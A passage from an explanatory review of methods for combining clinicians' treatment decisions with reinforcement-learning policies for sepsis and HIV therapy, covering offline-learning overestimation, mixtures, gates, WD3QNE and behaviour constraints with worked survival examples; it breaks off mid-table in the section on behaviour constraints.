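# Combining clinicians' decisions with reinforcement-learning treatment policies: methods, evidence and the safety case

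## What are a clinician policy and a learned policy, and why combine them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience a rule for making a series of decisions whose results show only later. Researchers have applied it to hospital records to try to improve treatments that need a new decision every few hours. Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become a standard test case. Doctors in intensive care treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. The best doses of fluid and vasopressor for a given patient remain uncertain, and practice varies widely.

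A policy is a rule that gives the treatment to choose, or the probability of each treatment, for each state a patient may be in. The clinician policy, which the technical literature calls the behaviour policy, is the pattern of treatment that clinicians follow. Researchers usually estimate it from records. A learned policy is one that reinforcement learning produces. Learned policies sometimes recommend treatment that would harm the patient. One family of remedies uses a combined policy, in which the clinician policy and the learned policy jointly determine treatment.

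### Sepsis treatment as a series of decisions

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system derived from the records of American intensive care units. Most work on sepsis borrows its set-up, which divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the state is a summary of what the record shows about the patient. The AI Clinician used 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and earlier doses of fluid and vasopressor. It sorted patients with similar values into 750 groups and treated each group as one state.

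Studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis often divide treatment into four-hour steps, which is a long time in septic shock. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called the interval "quite coarse" in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, but defended it as a first trade-off between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) listed thirteen sepsis studies, eleven of which used four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients and found that the policies learned at one and two hours did best overall, provided that training used a fixed estimate of the clinician policy.

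An action is the treatment for one step, consisting of a total volume of fluid and a maximum dose of vasopressor. Each has five levels, the lowest being none, which makes 25 possible actions. Researchers choose the boundaries between levels. The AI Clinician's boundaries came from the spread of doses in the data. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) redrew the fluid levels after a critical care physician advised them on clinically relevant amounts.

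| Level | Fluid in four hours, AI Clinician | Fluid in four hours, Tang and colleagues | Vasopressor, AI Clinician (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 mL | under 500 mL | up to 0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 mL | 500 mL–1 L | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 mL | 1–2 L | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 mL | over 2 L | over 0.45 |

The difference affects how to interpret any result. For example, the AI Clinician's grid classes 600 mL and three litres of fluid as the same treatment.

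The reward turns the outcome into a number. In training, the AI Clinician received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient had died, with no reward before then. Blood pressure would have given quicker feedback, but Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which improving such short-term readings led to worse survival. Their reward leaves out everything else a patient may care about, so a dose that saves the patient but causes severe side effects earns the same +100 as one that saves the patient with milder effects.

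The action value, written Q, is the expected long-term outcome of giving a certain treatment now and following a stated policy afterwards. With π(a|s) for the probability that policy π gives treatment a in state s, the value of the whole policy in that state is the average of the action values, weighted by those probabilities:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right]$$

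Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the state four hours later, and γ is a discount factor (0.99 in the AI Clinician) that makes later rewards count slightly less. In every state, the simplest learned policy picks the treatment with the highest estimated Q.

The clinician policy must also be estimated, because a patient's record contains only the treatment given, not how likely the same team was to choose another. Sun and Tang estimated these probabilities by finding the most similar patient states elsewhere in the data and counting how often each of the 25 actions followed. The result blends the habits of many doctors across patients who look alike in the data, and may not match how any individual doctor treats. The counts can also be wrong because, as *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes, late entries and documentation mistakes can make the recorded treatment differ from the one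 the patient received.

### Why offline learning overrates rare treatments

In games and robotics, reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, calls this approach infeasible and unethical with patients. Medical work therefore relies on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy only from records of past treatment.

That restriction is known to make the program overestimate the value of some treatments. The usual algorithm improves its estimate of Q(s, a) by moving it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward now plus the discounted value of the treatment with the highest estimate at the next step. Every estimate contains some error, and the error is largest where the data are sparsest. Taking the maximum favours treatments whose values are overestimated, and the inflated values then feed into the estimates for earlier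 states in the patient's course. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying fault extrapolation error. A program that can experiment corrects the error by trying the overrated treatment, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate, but a program learning offline gets no new data with which to correct it.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this can be on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data, which one copy had gathered through its own actions. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's and its value estimates diverged. Controlling a simulated robot is very different from treating patients, but they note that real-world problems are larger than theirs, which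 would make thin data more common. Later algorithms penalise treatments that lack support in the data. The penalty helps, but according to *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained this way may still assign high values to weakly supported treatments.

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Take one patient state, one decision, and three vasopressor doses.

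| Dose | Clinician policy | Learned policy | True survival | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The model's survival estimates are right for the low and medium doses but badly wrong for the high dose, because the records include few patients who received it. Suppose the records hold 100 patients in this state, about ten of whom had the high dose. If nine of those ten lived, the model's estimate is 0.90. With a true survival probability of 0.74, at least nine of ten patients would survive by chance about 22% of the time. Among a thousand patients on the high dose, a survival rate of 90% would almost never occur.

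The true value of the clinician policy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.800. For the learned policy it is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.74 = 0.762. The same sums with the model's estimates rank the learned policy higher, at 0.874 against 0.816 for the clinicians. A hospital that trusted the model and switched to the learned policy would expect about 58 more survivors per thousand patients but would get 38 fewer. The best available policy gives everyone the medium dose and has a value of 0.820. The clinicians could therefore improve by 0.020, which is less than the 0.038 lost by switching to the learned policy.

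### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to do this with real records. Komorowski and colleagues built it on MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, using 17,083 admissions with sepsis and up to 72 hours of data around the onset of each. They excluded patients whose treatment doctors had apparently withdrawn, because stopping vasopressors in a dying patient no longer aims at survival and including those decisions would have distorted what the program learned. In 80% of the admissions, they counted how often each treatment in each of the 750 states led to each other state, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used a standard procedure called policy iteration to find the treatment with the highest action value in every state. They repeated the process 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the version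 with the best lower confidence bound on the remaining 20%.

They tested the learned policy on a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used. The median value was 56.9 for the clinician policy and 84.5 for the learned policy. These are discounted scores on the scale from −100 to +100, and they do not translate directly into survival rates. The learned policy recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than patients had received. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the learned policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and it rose as doses went further above or below the recommendation. The authors claimed from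 these results that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. Other researchers soon disputed the evaluation.

Komorowski and colleagues claimed less for the AI Clinician than its reception suggested. In their 2019 reply, they called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and stressed that they had limited its choices to treatments clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, just under a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less, and the estimates for those states deserve the least trust. The restriction also means that the AI Clinician was already, in a weak sense, a combined policy.

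Researchers have since made the same kind of argument with larger studies. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals to study when patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should start a second one, vasopressin. According to Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%, and care that agreed with the model was associated with lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at such decisions.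 Agreement with a model can be associated with survival because the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations differed from the others to begin with.

Learned policies for sepsis often recommend more vasopressor than clinicians give. The policies in *Smart Imitator*, which learns from imperfect clinical decisions, follow clinicians' general pattern as illness worsens but still recommend more of the drug. Doctors may be giving too little, or the algorithm may be overestimating the value of doses that rarely appear in the data. The recommendations alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

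### The case for combining, and the doubt

In the three-dose example, the clinicians correctly avoid the high dose but wrongly prefer the low dose to the medium one. The learned policy correctly ranks medium above low but is wrong about the high dose. A rule that followed each policy only where it was right would choose the medium dose and do better than both. The difficulty is finding out where each policy is right for real patients.

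Such disagreements occur in real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, studied low blood pressure in 15,653 intensive care stays and identified 19 groups of similar patients whom clinicians treated in different ways. In one group, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other readings, including lactate and urine output, were not concerning. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors anyway, perhaps reacting to the pressure alone, while two of the three learned policies advised no treatment. The learned policies may well be right in this case. In another group, patients had already received a great deal of fluid and vasopressor and needed high levels of oxygen. Clinicians limited fluid, plausibly for fear of it building up in the lungs, whereas the learned policies recommended both fluid and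 vasopressor. For the patients with the most severe low pressure, two learned policies recommended no treatment, which few doctors would accept. They probably did so because most of these patients died regardless of treatment, so the data showed little benefit from treating them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know who was right in each case, but the examples show that it isn't safe to follow either the clinicians or the learned policies by default.

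Clinicians also know things that the record omits. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation by Oberst and Sontag of patients with sepsis, some of whom had diabetes. The researchers hid blood sugar and diabetes from the learning program. For a patient whose other vital signs were normal, its model predicted a high chance of recovery, but a nurse who measured the patient's blood sugar would have known that the prediction was too optimistic. Real records have such gaps as well. One critique of the AI Clinician described a patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed near 50 mmHg, well below the recommended 65, for more than ten hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that something outside the data most probably explained the doctors' decision.

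This argument is weaker than it looks for some kinds of combination. A clinician policy estimated from records can draw only on what those records contain. It may reflect the caution that doctors showed, on average, towards patients with certain readings, but it cannot include what the doctor at the bedside has just noticed about this patient, which only that doctor can supply.

The remaining argument concerns trust. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, observes that recommendations have an effect only if someone carries them out. A doctor can check a recommendation close to normal practice against experience, which makes it easier to accept. But acceptance is valuable only when the recommendation is good, and a doctor may be more likely to accept a mildly wrong dose that looks familiar than a wildly wrong one.

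Combining the two policies may not help, because each can pass on its errors. The AI Clinician paper starts from evidence that current use of fluids and vasopressors is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. A method that pulls recommendations towards current practice also pulls them towards that harm. Clinicians can also accept the system's errors. Suppose that in the three-dose example the system always advises the high dose, which it rates highest, and that doctors accept the advice in a share p of cases and otherwise treat as before. True survival is then 0.800 − 0.06p. At p = 0.5 it is 0.770, and if doctors always accept it is 0.740, which is worse than under the learned policy by itself. Human oversight protects patients here only to the extent that doctors reject bad advice more often than good advice.

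### Where the two policies can meet

The clinician policy and the learned policy can meet in training, when the system computes a recommendation, or at the bedside.

During training, the clinician policy shapes what the program learns. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the data when it estimates values. In Sun and Tang's version for sepsis, the program skips any treatment whose estimated probability under the clinician policy falls below a threshold. The AI Clinician's rule of five recorded transitions is a cruder restriction of the same type. Training produces a single policy, so a user cannot tell how much of a recommendation came from the clinicians' habits and how much from the estimated outcomes.

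A system can instead keep the two policies separate until it makes a recommendation. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among the 25 actions. The language model generates one or more candidate treatments for each patient, and a separate numerical model chooses among them by estimated long-term value, favoring candidates on which its two internal estimates agree. The system simply imitates clinicians when there is only one candidate, and the value estimates gain influence as the number of candidates increases.

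In the three-dose example, that influence can reduce true survival to 0.790, slightly below what the clinicians achieve unaided. This happens when four candidates are drawn from the clinician policy and the preference for agreement is left out. The high dose is among the four 34% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, because the model rates it at 0.90. Pei and colleagues themselves warn that drawing candidates from an imitation of clinicians does not guarantee that enough recorded cases support each choice.

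At the bedside, the system works with an actual clinician. Tang and colleagues' system offers a set of treatments estimated to be about equally good for survival, so the doctor can choose among them based on side effects, available equipment or the patient's wishes. Other designs give one recommendation and rely on the doctor to override it, or give none and leave the decision to the doctor when the system has little basis for a recommendation. One system may combine clinicians' decisions with a learned policy at several stages. The AI Clinician, for example, had limits on rare treatments built in during training and was intended to advise doctors, who would make the final judgement.

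The evidence that can show a combination is safe depends on where the two policies are combined. If the program combines them using an estimate of the clinician policy, researchers can compute the probability of every recommendation and try to evaluate the combined policy on past patients' records, with all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. If a clinician combines them at the bedside, past records can't be used this way, because they don't show how doctors would have responded to the system's advice. In 2023, five years after the AI Clinician was published, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* still treated it as an open question whether clinicians working with such a system do better than clinicians without one.

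## How are two policies merged into one recommendation?

The simplest way to merge two policies is to give each a fixed share of every decision. If w is the learned policy's share, the combined policy gives treatment a in state s with probability

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=w\,\pi_{\text{learned}}(a\mid s)+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a\mid s)$$

With w = 0.5, the low, medium and high vasopressor doses in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. True survival is then 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.74 = 0.781, which is halfway between the clinicians' 0.800 and the learned policy's 0.762.

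### Why a fixed mixture cannot beat the better policy

For a single decision, the value of a fixed mixture always lies between the values of its two parts. Putting the mixture into the formula for the value of a policy gives

$$V_{\text{mix}}(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)=w\,V_{\text{learned}}(s)+(1-w)\,V_{\text{clinician}}(s)$$

If w is the same for every patient, the mixed policy's average outcome in any group is a weighted average of the two policies' outcomes, so it cannot be better than both. A hospital that knew which policy was better would therefore do best to follow that policy alone. Mixing is useful only as a hedge against choosing the wrong one. If a hospital wrongly trusted the learned policy, mixing at w = 0.5 would result in 19 fewer survivors per thousand, compared with 38 fewer if it followed the learned policy alone. The proof covers only single decisions.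 Over several steps, following a learned policy only part of the time can be worse than following either policy throughout.

Tuning w on the model's own estimates does not help. In the example, the estimated value of the mixture rises steadily from 0.816 at w = 0 to 0.874 at w = 1, while true survival falls. The tuning would therefore set w = 1 and leave every decision to the learned policy.

A hospital is also unlikely to choose a patient's dose at random. If the system instead recommends the most probable dose under the mixture, the result changes abruptly with w. When w is below about 0.45, every patient receives the low dose and survival is 0.800. Above that, every patient receives the high dose and survival drops to 0.740, which is worse than under either policy. The medium dose, which is best, is never recommended because it is never the most probable.

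Another method averages the doses themselves. Clinicians in the example most often give the low dose and the learned policy the high dose, so the midpoint is the medium dose and survival is 0.820. Averaging works here because survival peaks between the two doses. It can fail badly when there are two good treatments with poor ones in between. For example, one policy might treat an infection with a full dose of one antibiotic, and the other with a full dose of a different antibiotic. Either might cure the patient, but half a dose of each could leave both drugs too weak to work. A mixture of probabilities avoids this problem because it only gives treatments that one of the policies would have given.

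### Gates

A gate decides, patient by patient, which of two policies to follow. Unlike a fixed mixture, it can do better than both of them, because each policy may be better for some patients. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, with these survival probabilities:

| | Clinician policy | Learned policy | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Type B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
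| All patients | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A gate that always chose the wrong policy would yield 0.68. One that is right with probability p for both types yields 0.68 + 0.05p, so it beats the clinicians when p exceeds 0.4 and the learned policy alone when p exceeds 0.6. A gate that chooses between the policies with equal probability yields 0.705, the same as a fixed mixture with w = 0.5. The gate must be right more than half the time to beat the learned policy because following that policy for everyone is already the right choice for type B, where more lives are at stake.

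The two kinds of error need not be equally likely. If the gate is right with probability p_A for type A and p_B for type B, its value is 0.68 + 0.02p_A + 0.03p_B. A cautious gate might always keep type A patients with the clinicians and hand type B patients to the learned policy with probability q. Its value would be 0.70 + 0.03q, which is never below the clinicians' value and exceeds the learned policy's 0.71 when q is above one third. This approach works only if the gate can reliably recognise type A patients.

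The record shows only the outcome of the treatment a patient received, so nobody can check directly whether a gate chose correctly for that patient. Designers have to compare estimated values instead, and a gate that relies on wrong estimates repeats their errors. In the three-dose example, such a gate would choose the learned policy. To do better, it needs other information, such as how many similar patients the records contain.

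Designers also can't assume the learned policy is usually better than the clinicians' decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) compares four learned policies with clinicians' decisions on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Each score is the negative of the accumulated SOFA points, which measure organ failure, so scores closer to zero are better. The clinicians' decisions scored −6.13. The paper's proposed method scored −5.40, but the other three learned policies scored worse than the clinicians, between −6.54 and −7.32. The standard errors are around 2, larger than any gap between the clinicians and a learned policy, so this ranking is uncertain.

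### A gate for sepsis

In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) built a gate for fluid and vasopressor doses. They used the records of 15,415 adults in MIMIC-III, with the usual four-hour steps and 25 treatments. A neural network first compressed each patient's history into 128 numbers, so two patients count as similar when their whole courses resemble each other, not just their latest readings.

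The gate combines two policies, which the paper calls experts. The neighbour-based expert finds the 300 states in the training records that are most similar to the patient's current state and keeps those of patients who survived. It then bases each treatment's probability on how often clinicians gave it to these survivors, so it is in effect a clinician policy that leaves out patients who died.

Copying only survivors introduces a bias. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 80 are mildly ill and 20 severely ill. None of the mildly ill patients receives a vasopressor, and 76 of them survive. All of the severely ill patients receive one, and ten of them survive. Clinicians gave the drug to 20% of all patients, but only ten of the 86 survivors (12%) received it. An expert that copies the survivors would therefore use the drug less than clinicians did, even if it had saved all ten. Peng and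 colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their neighbour-based expert recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did and very rarely recommended a vasopressor. They suggest that the surviving neighbours had been healthier to begin with.

The other expert is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the action value of each treatment. Peng and colleagues turned these estimates into probabilities, with nearly equal probabilities for treatments with nearly equal values. To limit overestimation, they penalised values above 3, the largest reward they had observed at any step. They also barred treatments that clinicians had given in fewer than 1% of the 300 most similar states. This rule is lenient, since three recorded cases are enough to allow a treatment. The network still recommended the maximum level of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as physicians gave it.

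The gate uses nine features. Seven describe the patient: age, other illnesses, SOFA score, the oxygen concentration supplied, level of consciousness, and blood levels of urea nitrogen and albumin. The other two are the length of the record so far and the largest distance to the patient's neighbours in the data. The gate multiplies each feature in the list x by a weight from the list θ, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a number g between 0 and 1:

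$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot x+b)}},\qquad \pi_{\text{gate}}(a\mid s)=g(x)\,\pi_{\text{neighbour}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{network}}(a\mid s)$$

The merged policy is a mixture whose weight, set by a gate, varies from patient to patient. Peng and colleagues reasoned that the neighbour-based expert does badly for unusual patients, whose nearest neighbours are not very similar to them, while the network may fit poorly where data are plentiful. The gate should therefore give the network more weight for unusual patients. But these are also the patients for whom data are sparsest and the network's estimates least trustworthy, so both policies may be poor for them.

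To train the gate, Peng and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the combined policy the highest estimated value on past records. The estimate gives more influence to patients whose recorded treatment the combined policy would probably have chosen too, and corrects the result with a model. Because the search can get stuck, they ran it from 1,000 random starting points and kept the best result. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to favour one that is high by chance. They could not evaluate policies reliably on mortality, so they used the change in a predicted risk of death from one step to the next as the reward. The predictor had a test accuracy of 73.1%.

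They then estimated the value of each policy on the quarter of patients they had set aside. They had no single agreed way to do this for the gate, so they report two estimates, each using a different model for the correction.

| What the state summarises | Physicians | Neighbour-based expert | Deep network | Gate (two estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings only | 3.76 | 3.73 | 4.06 | 3.93 and 4.31 |
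| Whole history | 3.76 | 4.46 | 4.23 | 5.03 and 5.72 |

With the whole history, the gate comes out ahead on both estimates, but its lead is uncertain. The two estimates for the gate differ by 0.69, more than the 0.57 by which the lower one exceeds the neighbour-based expert. With current readings only, the gate falls below the deep network on one estimate. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the test data, the gate did worse than the comparison policy in some of them.

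The gate's recommendation matched the neighbour-based expert's in 87% of states and the network's in 26%. In 4.4% of cases it matched neither, which can happen because the gate blends the two experts' probabilities. Suppose one expert gives three treatments probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the other gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. With equal weights the blend is 0.275, 0.40 and 0.325, so the gate recommends the second treatment, although it was neither expert's first choice. That may be a sensible compromise, but a doctor could not trace the recommendation to either expert.

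### The forerunner in HIV, and gates that prefer human rules

The idea came from HIV treatment, in which doctors change drug combinations as the virus becomes resistant. *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection* (Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues, 2017) used data on 32,960 patients and 312 drug combinations. One of its policies matched each patient to others with similar treatment histories. The other modelled each patient as moving between seven hidden states of health and planned treatment in six-month steps over five years. The gate was a random forest, a classifier made up of decision trees (500 here). Its inputs included the patient's distance from others in the data and the length of the treatment history.

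On 3,000 test patients, the gate scored 11.47 on a long-term measure that combined virus levels, immune cell counts and resistance mutations. The history-based policy scored 9.48 and the planning policy 6.34. The gate also scored highest under two other evaluation methods. It used the planning policy about 26% of the time, more often for patients who had long histories or no close matches in the data. Parbhoo and colleagues compared their policies with a random choice of drugs, not with what the doctors had prescribed, so their results suggest that a gate can outperform the policies it combines but don't show whether it would improve on ordinary care.

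*Counterfactual reasoning with dynamic switching models for HIV therapy selection* (2017) later combined the two approaches when modelling the patient, before deriving any policy, instead of choosing between finished policies. This lets researchers compare a predicted response with the recorded one, at least for the drugs the patient took, whereas they have no record of what the other policy would have achieved. In sepsis, according to Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Liu and colleagues switched between two learned policies depending on the patient's state.

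Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021), in *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*, gave human judgement explicit priority. Their gate chooses between human treatment rules and a classifier learned from data. They trained it to follow the rules as often as possible while keeping classification errors low. The gate is interpretable, so users can see when to follow the rules and when to avoid them. They applied it to HIV and major depression. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the classifier doesn't estimate a treatment's long-term value, but a gate for a learned policy could be trained with the same preference. It would resemble the cautious gate above, which leaves patients with the clinicians unless there is good reason to move them.

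### WD3QNE: clinicians in the training target

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, present a sepsis system called WD3QNE, whose final E stands for expertise. The clinicians enter through the training target, normally r + γ max Q(s′, a′), towards which the network moves its estimates. Wu and colleagues found that one common way of computing the value of the next step tends to overestimate it and another tends to underestimate it, so they used a weighted average of the two. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, who are mildly ill, they replaced that average with

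$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{clinician}})$$

where a′ is the treatment that the clinicians actually gave at the next step. The Q in this formula is still the network's own estimate. The clinicians supply the treatment, and the network supplies its value.

In the three-dose example, suppose a mildly ill patient reaches that state next and the clinicians give the low dose. An ordinary target would use the network's highest estimate, the mistaken 0.90 for the high dose, whereas the WD3QNE target uses the low dose's estimate of 0.80, which happens to be correct. The overestimate therefore no longer spreads to earlier decisions. But if treatment ends with this decision, the rule doesn't correct the 0.90 itself, and the network will keep recommending the high dose.

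After training, clinicians' decisions play no part in WD3QNE's recommendations. The network receives 37 readings about the patient, which don't include the SOFA score, and recommends the treatment with the highest estimated value, whether the illness is mild or severe. The rule can't be applied at this stage because it depends on the clinicians' next treatment, which hasn't been chosen when a doctor needs advice. WD3QNE is therefore a learned policy whose training made some use of clinicians' decisions, and it offers no protection at the bedside beyond what the network has learned.

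Wu and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC-III and on 1,500 patients from an external database of American intensive care units. WD3QN is the same system without the clinician component.

| Policy | Expected return, MIMIC-III | Estimated survival, MIMIC-III | Estimated survival, external data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 14.11 | 83.26% | not reported |
| WD3QN | 23.08 | 97.49% | 94.62% |
| WD3QNE | 23.63 | 97.81% | 95.83% |

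The clinician component adds 0.32 percentage points on MIMIC-III, about 2% of the total estimated gain over clinicians. It adds 1.21 points on the external data, though Wu and colleagues selected those patients for having fewer missing values.

Taken literally, the MIMIC-III figures mean that the system would prevent 87% of deaths by changing only the doses of fluid and vasopressor. That is hard to believe, largely because of how Wu and colleagues estimated survival. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had used a similar method in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. They grouped recorded states by the return expected under clinicians' treatment and calculated the share of patients in each group who died, which gave a curve relating return to mortality. They then estimated the average return of a learned policy and read the matching mortality off the curve. The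 curve describes patients whom clinicians treated, and it may not hold for patients treated differently.

The relationship between return and survival also depends on the choice of readings. Wu and colleagues drew one curve for a version with 45 readings and another for the version with 37, so a return of 20.92 corresponds to 94.29% survival for one network, while a higher return of 21.52 corresponds to only 89.35% for another. A difference of a third of a point between two such figures is weak evidence that the clinician component helps.

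The choice to follow clinicians in mild illness is also questionable. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Raghu and colleagues that mildly ill patients survived more often when the learned policy was closer to the clinicians' treatment, and conclude that clinicians are more reliable for such patients. This doesn't follow, because better survival when actual doses match the model's is at least as much evidence for the model as for the clinicians, and it can't show which of them is right when they disagree. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, interpreted a similar pattern as a sign that their learned policy might be valid. They found it at SOFA scores of 5 to 15. Below 5, few patients died and mortality hardly varied with dose. *medDreamer* (2025), a more recent sepsis system, shows the pattern in all severity groups except the most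 severe. That lends some support to the observation for mild illness, but not to the conclusion that clinicians are more reliable there.

A better reason to distrust learned policies in mild illness comes from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), in which networks of a related type were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. WD3QNE recommends lower vasopressor doses than D3QN, a plainer network, but its doses are still higher than the clinicians'. Comparing the two networks can't show what the clinicians contributed, because D3QN also lacks WD3QNE's new weighted average.

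The same 2020 study found the opposite fault in severe illness. Physicians commonly gave the maximum doses of both fluid and vasopressor, but the networks rarely did. Raghu and colleagues likewise warned against relying on their model at SOFA scores above 15, where they had very little data. WD3QNE leaves clinicians' decisions out of the training target for these patients. Wu and colleagues argue that the best treatment for severe illness is unsettled, so there is little expertise to draw on. That may be true, but it doesn't make the network's recommendation any safer.

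### Ensembles and voting

More recent work merges policies by letting several models contribute to each recommendation. In Pei and colleagues' system, the model that imitates clinicians only proposes treatments. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026), two classifiers that imitate clinicians, XGBoost and TabNet, can override the reinforcement-learning agent. The system chooses among no treatment, fluid, vasopressor, and both together, and the classifiers predict treatment from the patient's readings. If either classifier gives fluid or vasopressor a probability above a set threshold, the system recommends the more probable of the two treatments. Otherwise it follows the agent.

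The classifiers can replace the agent's choice with fluid or a vasopressor, but never with no treatment. The rule is therefore conservative in only one direction, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as conservative and safety-oriented. This is a serious gap in a system meant to guard against harmful drug doses. If the agent recommends a vasopressor and both classifiers assign a very high probability to clinicians giving nothing, neither fluid nor vasopressor reaches the threshold, so the agent's recommendation stands.

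The rule also differs from a majority vote, because one confident classifier is enough to override the agent. If each classifier wrongly passed the threshold for 5% of patients, and their errors were independent, at least one of the two would do so for nearly 10%. Requiring two of the three models to agree would remove many of these mistakes, but fewer if the models learn from the same records and share errors.

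Reported accuracy, meaning agreement with the recorded treatment, rose from 80% for the agent alone to 83% for the ensemble. Most of the improvement was in treatments that the agent handled badly. The agent alone identified 15% of the cases in which clinicians had given only fluid, and just 5% of its fluid-only recommendations matched the recorded treatment. The ensemble identified 60% of those cases, and 50% of its fluid-only recommendations matched. For combined treatment, the share of cases identified fell from 78% to 70%, as one might expect, because the rule can override the agent with either drug but not with both.

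This kind of accuracy can't show that merging improves care, since a system that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without changing care. The average reward would be more informative, because it depends on survival over the next 48 hours and on blood pressure, oxygen and lactate. Kumar and colleagues report an average reward of −0.33 for the agent but none for the ensemble.

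## How is a learned policy kept within what clinicians accept?

A designer can also let the learned policy make every recommendation but limit what it may recommend. The limit can come from clinicians' recorded habits, written clinical rules, or a cap on a separately measured harm. A limit based on recorded habits is called a behaviour constraint, and it keeps the learned policy's choices within a range set by the clinician policy.

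### Excluding treatments that clinicians rarely give

The bluntest behaviour constraint is batch-constrained learning, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues that Sun and Tang adapted for sepsis. In formal terms, with a threshold τ:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\,:\,\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\tau} Q(s,a)$$

The same restriction applies to the training target, so an inflated value for a rare treatment cannot spread to earlier decisions. In the three-dose example, τ = 0.15 removes the high dose, which clinicians choose only 10% of the time. The policy then picks the medium dose, which is the best of the three, though the result depends on the threshold.

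| Threshold τ | Doses left | Dose chosen | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or lower | low, medium, high | high | 0.740 |
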